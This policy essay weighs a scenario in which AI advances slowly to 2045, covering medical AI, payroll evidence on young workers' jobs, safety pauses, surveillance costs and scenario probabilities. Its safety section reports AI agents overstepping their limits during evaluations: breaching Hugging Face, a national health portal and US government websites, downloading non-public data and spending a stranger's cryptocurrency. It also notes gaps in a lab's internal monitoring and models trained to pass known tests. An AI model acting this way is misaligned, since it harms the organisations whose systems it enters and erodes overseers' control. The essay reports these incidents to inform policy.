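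Sometimes the model itself is the problem. Before anyone independent had tested it, hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Hospitals needed a better model, but they also needed to ask for evidence before signing the contract.

In other cases, developers give a capable model the wrong task. One American program chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients who were just as ill. In a simulation, predicting illness instead raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A more capable model would only have predicted costs more accurately.

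Public missions could deal with many of these obstacles. They could train teachers and doctors, make hospital records compatible, and require a local test before purchase. They could also publish the results, which would give people a reason to trust the programs that work. Slow progress would let hospitals rely more on trial evidence, because the program on sale would be more likely to resemble the one tested. MASAI, for example, published its final results more than four years after it began.

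### What faster progress might add

The largest loss from slower AI could be in medicine. AI that proposed better drugs or explained poorly understood diseases would help people who have no treatment today, and whom careful deployment of current AI cannot help.

Some early evidence suggests that AI can find new drugs. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine reported results for a drug against a disease that scars the lungs. AI had helped choose both the protein the drug targets and the drug molecule itself. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was small, so larger ones are needed to show whether the drug works.

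The case also shows that AI has so far saved little of the total time needed to develop a drug. Insilico had chosen the molecule by early 2021, and the mid-stage results came out four years later. If a drug takes five years of laboratory work and eight years of human trials and approval, using AI to halve the laboratory time would get it to patients after 10.5 years instead of 13.

AI that picked better drug candidates would make more difference than AI that worked faster. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they don't work well enough or cause harm. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments. Nobody has shown that more capable general models can raise the success rate this much. Predicting what a drug will do in the human body depends on data that researchers may not have, and more computing power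 can't fully replace that data.

Faster progress might also help places with few doctors. In the slower scenario, AI only assists medical staff, so it is of little use to patients who can't reach any. Some narrow programs can already work alone. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, one detected 87.2% of cases of eye disease without a specialist checking the images. Replacing a doctor's judgement across many illnesses would be much harder, and GPT-4's high score came from written cases in which someone had already examined the patient and recorded the findings.

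If a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year arrived three years later because AI advanced more slowly, 30,000 more people would die. The same number would die if a health system took three years longer than necessary to adopt the treatment. The losses from slower AI therefore depend partly on whether governments in that scenario use the available tools better than they would if AI advanced faster.

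The effect on health also depends on how much AI progress slows. If AI capability stayed at its 2025 level, some treatments might never arrive. If it kept rising at a third of its recent pace, as in the slowest case worked out earlier, many discoveries could still come, but years later and too late for some patients who need them.

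## What would happen to jobs?

Slower AI may delay some treatments, but it should be easier on workers because labour stays central in this scenario. Even so, the CEPS participants who studied work expected total demand for labour to fall in all four futures they considered, including the one with slow growth and AI that assists workers.

According to Aires Gomes and colleagues, mid-skilled professionals would lose ground because AI could copy their work more easily. Manual and care work, which Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller call "skills of the hand and heart", is expected to gain, but this isn't guaranteed, because former office workers would compete for care jobs and hold down pay. The effect on unemployment would depend heavily on ageing, since unemployment need not rise if the workforce shrank as fast as the demand for labour.

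### Where assistance ends and replacement begins

The same program can assist a worker and replace one. Suppose ten clerks at an insurance company each settle 20 claims a day. If a program drafts their letters and each clerk can then settle 25, eight clerks can do the work of ten. The Swedish breast-screening trial was similarly ambiguous, since AI helped radiologists find more cancers but also reduced their reading by 44%.

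The CEPS participants thought the effect on jobs would vary by industry. In manufacturing, assistance might mean a sensor that warns of danger, which doesn't change how many workers a factory needs. In professional services, it might mean faster output, so a firm would need fewer workers unless it found more clients.

They also rejected the idea that AI mainly takes over "dull, dangerous and dirty" work. Much of that work is hard to automate, while translation, which AI does well, is safe and often enjoyable. Workers who keep their jobs could therefore lose the tasks they like most.

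### When higher productivity creates jobs

Whether the insurance company keeps ten clerks depends on how many more customers it wins by charging less. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. People don't file more tax returns when accountants charge less, so demand for tax preparation has a low elasticity. Demand for legal advice may be more elastic, because many people who need a lawyer can't afford one.

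The clerks became 25% more productive, so each claim needs 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 times as much labour as before, or 20% less. If prices fall by the same 20%, employment changes as follows, where ε is the elasticity:

new employment ÷ old employment = 0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1−ε)

The first 0.8 is the labour needed for each unit of output, and the second term is the growth in sales. The last column of the table shows what happens if prices fall by only 10%.

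| Elasticity | Sales if prices fall 20% | Jobs if prices fall 20% | Jobs if prices fall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | +25% | No change | −11% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% | −6% |

The 20% price cut depends on strong assumptions: labour is the company's only cost, the AI is free, and competition forces the company to pass on the whole saving. If wages make up half of its costs, or if it keeps half of the saving as profit, prices fall by only 10%. The elasticity of demand then has to exceed about 2.1 before the company adds any jobs. The example also holds wages fixed and ignores what customers do with the money they save, some of which would create jobs elsewhere.

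The formula doesn't include the speed of AI progress. A 25% productivity gain spread over twenty years is only about 1.1% a year, but it leads to the same 11% job loss if the elasticity is 0.5.

### Young workers in American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for effects of AI in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in a typical month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI language models.

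They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment grew by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay changed by similar amounts in exposed and other jobs. So far, there is little evidence that pay for less exposed work, which includes much manual work, is rising relative to pay for exposed work.

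Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to Claude (automation). It did not show the same decline where they used Claude to learn or to improve their own work (augmentation), and workers over 40 did slightly better in those occupations. This is the best evidence that the distinction matters in practice, although the pattern for augmentation was less clear in later usage data.

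Experience protected workers less in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. In those occupations, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended up to age 30. This fits the CEPS participants' concern about mid-skilled office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the 19% does not estimate how many jobs AI destroyed. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. The payroll sample may also overstate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey, a result consistent with no gap.

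### Interest rates and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed and drew attention to interest rates as an alternative. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, the gap barely changed. However, their measure of that reaction comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss part of the effect on office jobs.

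Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same ones that AI can help with. When the study looked at remote work and AI separately, exposure to each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When it included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

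Remote work could shift hiring from junior to senior workers because beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, which is harder when everyone is at home. Lambert and Schindler estimate that, compared with hiring of carpenters, about one in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from a junior worker to a senior one by 2025.

The American payroll data fit this account less well. Adjusting for remote work reduced the 18-point gap only to about 15 points, and young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the two teams disagree because Lambert and Schindler relied on online career profiles and job advertisements.

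The two causes may also have worked together. The essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks that people could do through a computer, which made them easier to hand to AI. It also points out that the share of junior hires began falling in early 2022, so AI chatbots can't have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it.

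### Little change in Danish pay

Studies of exposure compare occupations whether or not anyone in them uses AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured use directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as software development, teaching and office work. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

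The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at other firms.

Work changed more than pay did. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users whose employers promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% of users whose employers didn't. Some of the new work involved checking what the AI had written.

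Humlum and Vestergaard have the better evidence on how adopting AI affects a workplace, but their data end in December 2024. Their method would also miss an effect shared by firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. For example, a firm without AI might put off hiring because its managers expect to need fewer people later.

### How people use AI at work

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that just over half of the conversations on Claude's website were augmentation, meaning that the user learned something, got feedback or worked through a task with Claude. Automated use dominated when companies connected their own software directly to the model. An MIT Sloan article likewise describes much corporate AI adoption as aimed at automation.

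These labels describe conversations, so they can't show how many people an employer needs afterwards. Even if the clerks in the insurance example discussed every letter with the program, which would count as augmentation, two of them could still lose their jobs.

### What would carry over to a slower pace

Many firms are still learning what the models of 2026 can do, so effects on jobs could grow for years even if developers never released better ones. The shortfall in young people's employment widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Nobody knows whether AI caused this change or, if it did, how much came from better models and how much from wider use. Slower progress would ease only the pressure that comes from better models.

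Experienced workers should keep their advantage for longer if AI progresses slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and weaker at what they learn through practice. A plateau in AI capabilities would preserve that difference. Experienced workers could then feel secure while beginners struggled to get experience.

The near-zero effects in Denmark are a poor guide to 2045, because two years is a short time for firms to reorganise. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for Danish workers who changed occupation after adopting chatbots than for other employed workers. These workers were too few to raise the average, but twenty years of slow change would give many more people time to do the same. Chatbots may not have caused the faster growth, since ambitious workers may be more likely both to try a new tool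 and to change jobs.

### Can governments steer AI towards workers?

Most of the CEPS experts expected government-driven research to favour augmentation. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give economic reasons for governments to intervene. They argue that companies invest too little in AI that helps workers because developers and employers have the wrong incentives, because past choices of technology shape later ones, and because much of the industry believes in automation for its own sake. Their nine proposals include investment in health care and education, changes to the tax code and legal protection for workers' expertise.

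Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The table lists their five types of technological change, with invented hospital examples.

| Type | Example | Likely effect on demand for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | A program writes up notes, so nurses see more patients | Depends on how many more patients the hospital treats |
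| Capital-augmenting | A program keeps a scanner running for more hours | Depends on whether the scanner needs more staff |
| Automating | A program reads scans alone | Falls for people who read scans |
| Expertise-levelling | A program lets nurses do a specialist's task | Rises for nurses, may fall for specialists |
| New task-creating | AI predicts disease early, and patients need trained advisers to act on it | Rises for people with the new skill |

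Acemoglu and colleagues regard only the creation of new tasks as clearly good for workers. The slower scenario's "augmentation" is much broader, and would include both the nurses' note-writing program and the one that lets them do a specialist's work. The tutoring tool that helped the weakest tutors most is also expertise-levelling. It helped their pupils, but could reduce what a school will pay for a very skilled tutor.

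The economist Gans shares the wish for more equal incomes, but he objects that nobody knows what pro-worker AI is, even after reading the paper meant to define it. The lack of a clear definition is a serious problem for a research ministry, which has to decide on grant applications before anyone knows how employers will use the results. For example, an applicant could truthfully describe the clerks' letter-writing program as a tool that assists workers.

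A ministry also has limited influence over the technology, since private companies develop the general models and spend far more on them. And governments do not always want to protect jobs. A health service with an ageing population and a tight budget, for example, has good reasons to want fewer staff per patient.

Governments have more control over jobs where they pay the workers. If AI makes nurses 25% more productive, a health ministry can keep all of them and treat up to 25% more patients, or treat the same number of patients with 20% fewer nurses. The choice depends on the ministry's staffing budget, not on the research grant that paid for the AI program.

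### Job design, bargaining and tax

Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller conclude that outcomes for workers depend more on job design and bargaining power than on the technology. Employers can design jobs so that beginners still learn. They could have a trainee handle some claims without AI and then review them with a senior clerk, or bring new staff into the office on the same days as their supervisors. Lambert and Schindler cite evidence that software engineers who sit near their colleagues get 18% more feedback on their work. If remote work is the main reason that firms hire fewer beginners, better management could reverse much of the decline.

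Bargaining affects who benefits from higher productivity. The ten insurance clerks could settle as many claims as before in a 32-hour week instead of a 40-hour one. If they worked the shorter week for the same weekly pay, all ten would keep their jobs and the company's costs wouldn't fall. But a rival that dismissed two of its ten clerks could charge less and take the company's customers, so an agreement covering the whole industry would be easier to sustain than one at a single company. Even then, customers would miss out on the lower prices that dismissals would make possible.

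Taxes on labour can make automation profitable when it otherwise would not be. Suppose a firm can employ an assistant for €40,000 plus €10,000 in social contributions, or buy a program that does the same work for €45,000. It buys the program, although the assistant would be cheaper without the contributions. Lower taxes on labour would remove this bias, but the contributions pay for pensions, and an ageing country needs more money for those. The CEPS participants proposed an extra tax on the firms that gain most from AI, which could replace some of the lost revenue.

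### Sleepwalking

The CEPS participants warned of a "sleepwalking scenario", in which change is so gradual that politicians ignore it until the effects are hard to reverse. They were describing a different future, in which AI grows slowly and automates work, but the warning applies to the slower scenario too, because a tool that assists workers can also reduce the number an employer needs.

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers with 40-year careers, so that 2,500 retire each year. An 11% fall in employment, spread over twenty years, removes about 560 jobs in the first year. Employers can manage this without dismissals or factory closures by hiring about 1,940 people instead of 2,500, which means 22% fewer young people enter the occupation.

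Ordinary statistics could easily miss this. In the American payroll data, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. The unemployment rate wouldn't show it either if young people stayed in education or took other work.

The participants asked whether support should go to workers who have already lost their jobs or to those who might lose them later. A graduate who hasn't found a first job belongs to neither group, and in many countries can't claim unemployment insurance without having worked.

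Employers would eventually lose out too. Someone who was 23 in 2026 will be 42 in 2045, an age at which people often supervise others. If experienced people still have to check AI's work, firms that stopped training beginners will have too few people who can do it. A single firm has little reason to keep training beginners, because a rival can hire them away once they are trained.

Governments could track hiring by age and occupation instead of waiting for layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish regular indicators that make this possible in the United States. A government could decide in advance to subsidise first jobs if the hiring of young people in exposed occupations lagged hiring elsewhere by a set amount for two years. The subsidy would make beginners cheaper to employ whether AI or remote work had caused the decline, so the government wouldn't have to wait for economists to agree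 on the cause.

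## Would this future be safer and more cohesive?

Slow change makes a fall in hiring easy to miss, but it also gives people longer to deal with AI that behaves dangerously. The CEPS participants welcomed slower progress because workers and firms would have time to adapt, and in 2026 many AI developers made a similar argument about safety. The organisers added in their handout that a world without AGI needs less global coordination and could be more cohesive.

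### The case for slowing down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories feared that automated research could speed AI up until nobody understood or controlled the results. As Fortune (2026) reported, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They didn't ask companies to slow down immediately.

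The effort had to be international because a company or country that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

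Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. The models of 2026 show many of the faults that researchers want to fix. He believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI behave as its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

The slower scenario would provide about that much time. The capabilities index has recently risen 15 points a year, so 6 to 12 months of progress is 7.5 to 15 points. In the slowest case worked out earlier, at 4.6 points a year, the same progress would take about 20 to 39 months, which is 14 to 27 months longer. This assumes that the index tracks the abilities that make a swarm dangerous, and that Amodei's guess is roughly right.

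The voluntary delays of 2026 were much shorter. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. At the recent pace, six weeks of progress is less than 2 points on the index. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

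Amodei wants a law that would make this wait much longer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports a proposed wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. If a company finishes a new frontier model every six months and the rule delays each successor by a full 90 days, new models would arrive every nine months, and progress would slow from 15 points a year to 10. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

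### Would anyone use the time?

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained internet access it should not have had, and used the pause to work on its security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. A separate review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

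Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was transferring more than 100 others. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it also dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued and made up for some of the delay.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company released new products in September and November as usual. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because its stock market prospectus disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

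Embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with nearly the same access as employees, could check such claims from inside a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Elon Musk suggested a weaker form of restraint. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research is unlikely to slow but companies can withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were taking part in an internal evaluation.

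In the slower scenario, scarce money, chips or ideas would slow AI progress without any agreement to pause, but nobody would be obliged to use the extra time. Aires Gomes and colleagues warn that slow growth raises the risk of complacency. The public missions in their scenario don't include AI safety research. Much of that research takes place inside the leading companies, so a long fall in private investment could shrink their safety teams along with their other teams. A government that wanted to benefit from slow progress would have to fund safety research itself.

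### Rivals and late breakthroughs

Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft of models, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook".

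Slowing down would carry a real risk if only one bloc did it. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months, or roughly 9 points at the recent pace. If American progress fell to 4.6 points a year while Chinese progress continued at 15, the lead would disappear in about ten months. This estimate probably exaggerates the danger, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer American methods to copy as they caught up. In his response to Amodei, thezvi thinks the American lead leaves room for more caution.

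Whether slow AI progress makes a country less secure depends on what caused it. If the same shortage slows every country, rivals gain little. A worldwide rise in energy costs, for example, would hold back laboratories in every bloc, though not equally.

A late breakthrough could undo the benefits of slow progress even if no rival had caught up. Suppose capability rises by 4.6 points a year until 2036, when researchers find a method that makes training a hundred times more efficient. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 12.8 points to the index, so the discovery would add 25.6 points, perhaps within a single generation of models. That is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and more than five years of progress at the slow pace. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, but reasoning models have already changed the pace of progress once.

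Institutions that had relaxed would struggle to deal with this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass.

Governments could prepare by passing laws that apply once a model reaches a certain capability. Another of Amodei's proposals would let a regulator block the training or use of a model that reached a set capability level without matching safety and security. Such a law would rarely affect developers during a slow decade, because few models would reach a new level. The regulator would still need staff who could run the tests after years without a dangerous result. Staff could keep in practice by testing AI for hospitals and schools.

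### AI agents in other people's systems

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was one of a number of incidents in which OpenAI's agents entered or disrupted other organisations' systems during research and evaluation. The company had informed more than 100 organisations by early October. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that the agents had gained access to the country's national health data portal in June. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* adds that OpenAI confirmed unauthorised access to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Department of Commerce.

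Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes one case in which a model altered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, and another in which a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged unauthorised access by their models. The companies blamed test environments wrongly connected to the internet.

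OpenAI responded by tightening its controls, notifying those affected and publishing a list of incidents. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the behaviour a "warning shot".

Few people regard the models involved as AGI, but the models could still enter a foreign government's system without permission. The CEPS handout is probably right that countries have less reason to negotiate over machines that might outwit everyone if no such machines exist. But countries would still need to tell one another about intrusions and agree on who must stop them.

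Slower progress would not remove this risk, because existing agents can already cause such incidents. The number of incidents depends on how many tasks agents carry out and how often a task goes wrong. If companies made each task half as likely to cause an intrusion but gave agents ten times as many tasks, there would be five times as many intrusions. Use could easily grow that much over twenty years in the slower scenario.

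### Reporting and testing between blocs

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* suggested that serious international cooperation might become possible only after serious incidents. In 2026, the United States and China agreed on their incident channel two months after the attack on Hugging Face. That timing fits the suggestion, but it doesn't show that the attack caused the agreement.

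A report between blocs would have to be fast and fairly short. Suppose an agent from an American company alters records at a Chinese hospital. The Chinese government would see an intrusion from American servers and might suspect an attack by the American government. The American side would need to say which systems the agent had reached and when, whether the company had stopped it, and whom the hospital could call. The hospital would also need technical details for repairs, which the company could share privately because a wider report might help other attackers or expose a weakness to a rival's intelligence service.

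Air crash investigations offer a model for investigating AI accidents. When an airliner crashes abroad, the country where it happened normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. If an AI system failed in a hospital, the hospital's country could lead, but much of the evidence would be in the developer's records, so the inquiry would depend on the developer's willingness to share them.

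Governments can't warn each other about an incident that the developer hasn't noticed. OpenAI didn't find three of four incidents from June until August or September. In October it was still analysing about 50 petabytes of data to find others, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Better monitoring inside companies might therefore prevent more misunderstandings than a faster telephone line between governments.

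Shared testing would be harder. The blocs could agree on a set of tests, have their own institutes run them on domestic models, and exchange the results, so no company would have to send its model abroad. But a developer could train its model to pass tests it knew in advance, and a foreign government could not be sure that the tested model was the one in use. The Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what kind of model its owner is training there.

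The blocs would probably find it easiest to start with tests of whether an agent stays within the systems it has permission to use, because neither side wants its own agents to start a crisis by accident. Tests of how well a model can attack computer networks would reveal military strength, so governments would have good reason to keep the results secret.

### Public power and private power

Public direction of AI research could make society more cohesive if people saw AI improve their hospitals and schools, and slower job losses would also help. But Aires Gomes and colleagues report that participants expected at least some rise in inequality in all four futures for work, and that none of these futures brought better jobs automatically.

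Many of the geopolitical futures also concentrated power. The participants associated market-driven research with oligopolies, in which a few companies dominate, and government-driven research with technocracies, in which officials and experts hold power. They gave the public a weak role in most futures and a slightly stronger one where companies led, though companies could weaken that role by shaping what users want.

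A state doesn't need better AI to watch its citizens. Suppose 10 million people each send 20 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens each. A language model reading all of them would process 6 billion tokens a day. Reading normally costs less than writing, but even at DeepSeek's output price of $3.96 per million tokens, this would cost the government about $24,000 a day, or under $9 million a year. At five seconds a message, the same work would take about 35,000 people reading eight hours a day.

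Those readers could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. The Centre for Future Generations argues that human institutions naturally spread power in this way, but that people could design AI workers to be loyal to a single leader. It warns that such workers could make coups possible even in established democracies.

Modest AI could also make surveillance less fair. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would raise 200,000 false alarms a day. The police would have to check them all, ignore most of them or punish innocent people.

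Military priorities could change the aims of public missions. If a government moved researchers and chips from hospitals to defence, it might classify the results, and voters could no longer judge how it had spent their money.

Some participants also worried about influence over the media. A mission for "democratic resilience" could help newspapers detect fake videos, but a ministry could also use it to decide which criticism counts as disinformation. A government that supplied every school with the same AI tutor would have some control over how pupils learned about its own record.

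In the market-led scenario, participants imagined companies acting in world politics almost like states, and people losing control over how automated systems treated them. The Centre for Future Generations finds early signs of private power in technology companies' threats to withdraw services from whole regions to win concessions.

A state has more power over people than a company does, because it can arrest them rather than just cut off a service, and citizens can't switch governments as easily as they can change chatbots. But voters in a democracy can remove a government, while customers can't vote on who runs a company. Public direction is therefore safer where courts, elections and the press still constrain those in power, and more dangerous elsewhere.

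The scenario's many small companies might offer less protection than they seem to. A large company with customers around the world can refuse to build a surveillance program, but a firm of forty people that depends on public contracts might not survive refusing.

Governments could limit misuse by deciding in advance what each mission's data is for. In the kidney-disease example, a law could forbid the police and border agencies from using the mission's hospital records, and an independent court could hear complaints. Such a law would be much harder to pass after the police had started to rely on the data.

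### Which risks would fall?

Slower capability growth, wider use of AI and divided governance affect each danger differently. The table gives the likely direction of each effect.

| Risk | Slower capability growth | Wider use of AI | Divided governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself faster than people can check it | Falls, unless a late breakthrough arrives | Little direct effect | Rises, because a joint limit is harder to enforce |
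| Cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI's help | New abilities arrive later, but existing ones still get cheaper | Depends on access and safeguards | Rises if one bloc has weak safeguards |
| Agents entering other organisations' systems | Little change, since current agents can already do this | Rises with the number of tasks, falls with better controls | Rises, because warnings are slower and blame is less certain |
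| Mass surveillance by the state | Little change | Depends on laws and courts | May rise if governments cite foreign threats |
| Power concentrated in a few companies | May fall if older models are good enough for most uses | Depends on who supplies public services | Could weaken global companies but protect national ones |

In the slowest case, cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the cost of training a model with a fixed level of ability by a factor of 2.1 a year (1.4 × 1.5), or about 1,700 over ten years. A model that cost €1 billion to train in 2026 would cost about €600,000 in 2036, which a criminal group might be able to afford.

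Slow progress would also narrow the advantage of those who own the best models. In the slowest case, the leading developers would gain 4.6 index points a year and an attacker with a fixed training budget about 4.1. At the recent pace, the leaders would gain 15 points and the attacker about 8. Governments would have more years to repair old software and screen orders for dangerous biological materials, but they could rely less on having better AI than their attackers.

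## How likely is this future?

A government that prepares for the slower scenario has less money and attention for other futures, so it needs some idea of how likely this one is. CEPS doesn't estimate the scenario's likelihood. Aires Gomes and colleagues write that the experts' agreement on how the drivers connect rested on "causal structure, not probability". The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British policymakers, also leaves estimates of likelihood out of its scope.

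AI progress slows in two of the five British futures, but that doesn't give slow progress a 40% chance, because a set chosen for variety will deliberately include some unlikely futures. For the first edition, in 2023, the office combined the two extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways. It discarded incoherent combinations until 13 remained, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative.

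Estimating a probability also requires deciding what would count as the slower scenario coming true. The Government Office for Science warns that the real future could move from one scenario into another. If AI slowed in 2028 and sped up again in 2035, the world would match the CEPS description for only seven years. A reasonable test is whether all four features hold for most of the years up to 2045.

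### Four features at once

A future with four features can't be more likely than its least likely feature, and it is usually much less likely. How much less depends on how the features are linked.

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose government-driven research has a 20% chance, slow growth 35%, augmentation 60% and divided governance 70%. If the four were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 3%.

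The CEPS experts expected government-driven research to lead to slow growth and augmentation, which would raise their chances above 35% and 60% respectively. But governments could also take charge of AI only once it has become powerful, in which case government-driven research would be a sign of fast progress. The table multiplies the chances from left to right.

| Assumption | Governments lead research | Growth is slow, if governments lead | AI augments workers, if both hold | Governance is divided | All four |
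|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 20% | 35% | 60% | 70% | About 3% |
| Public leadership slows AI | 20% | 80% | 90% | 70% | About 10% |
| Governments step in when AI is powerful | 20% | 15% | 90% | 70% | About 2% |

Most of the difference between 2% and 10% comes from the link between government-led research and slow growth. The record of public programmes only weakly supports that link. Even if the link were perfect, the scenario's probability could not exceed 20%, the chance that governments lead research.

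### Slow futures in other exercises

Other institutions have written scenarios in which AI progresses slowly, without starting from the CEPS drivers. If those scenarios had also included government-led research, that would be a modest reason to think slow progress and government-led research go together.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which developers run out of good data and then money. An older scenario, "Separate Silos", describes divided governance in a world of blocs that try to be self-sufficient. It is one of five futures for 2040 that the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021, and it focuses on trade and security in general rather than on AI.

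| Scenario | Pace of AI | Relations between countries | Who leads AI research | Cause of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPS slower scenario (to 2045) | Steady, without leaps | Competing blocs, divergent standards | Governments | Public direction, scarce resources, weak markets, divided rules |
| Slow Burn (to 2030) | Slows after 2028 | Rivalry and trade controls, but few escalations | Companies | Limits on compute, data and current methods |
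| Open Frontier (to 2030) | Slows after 2028 | American and Chinese spheres of influence | Companies in many countries | Conflict that disrupts the supply of chips |
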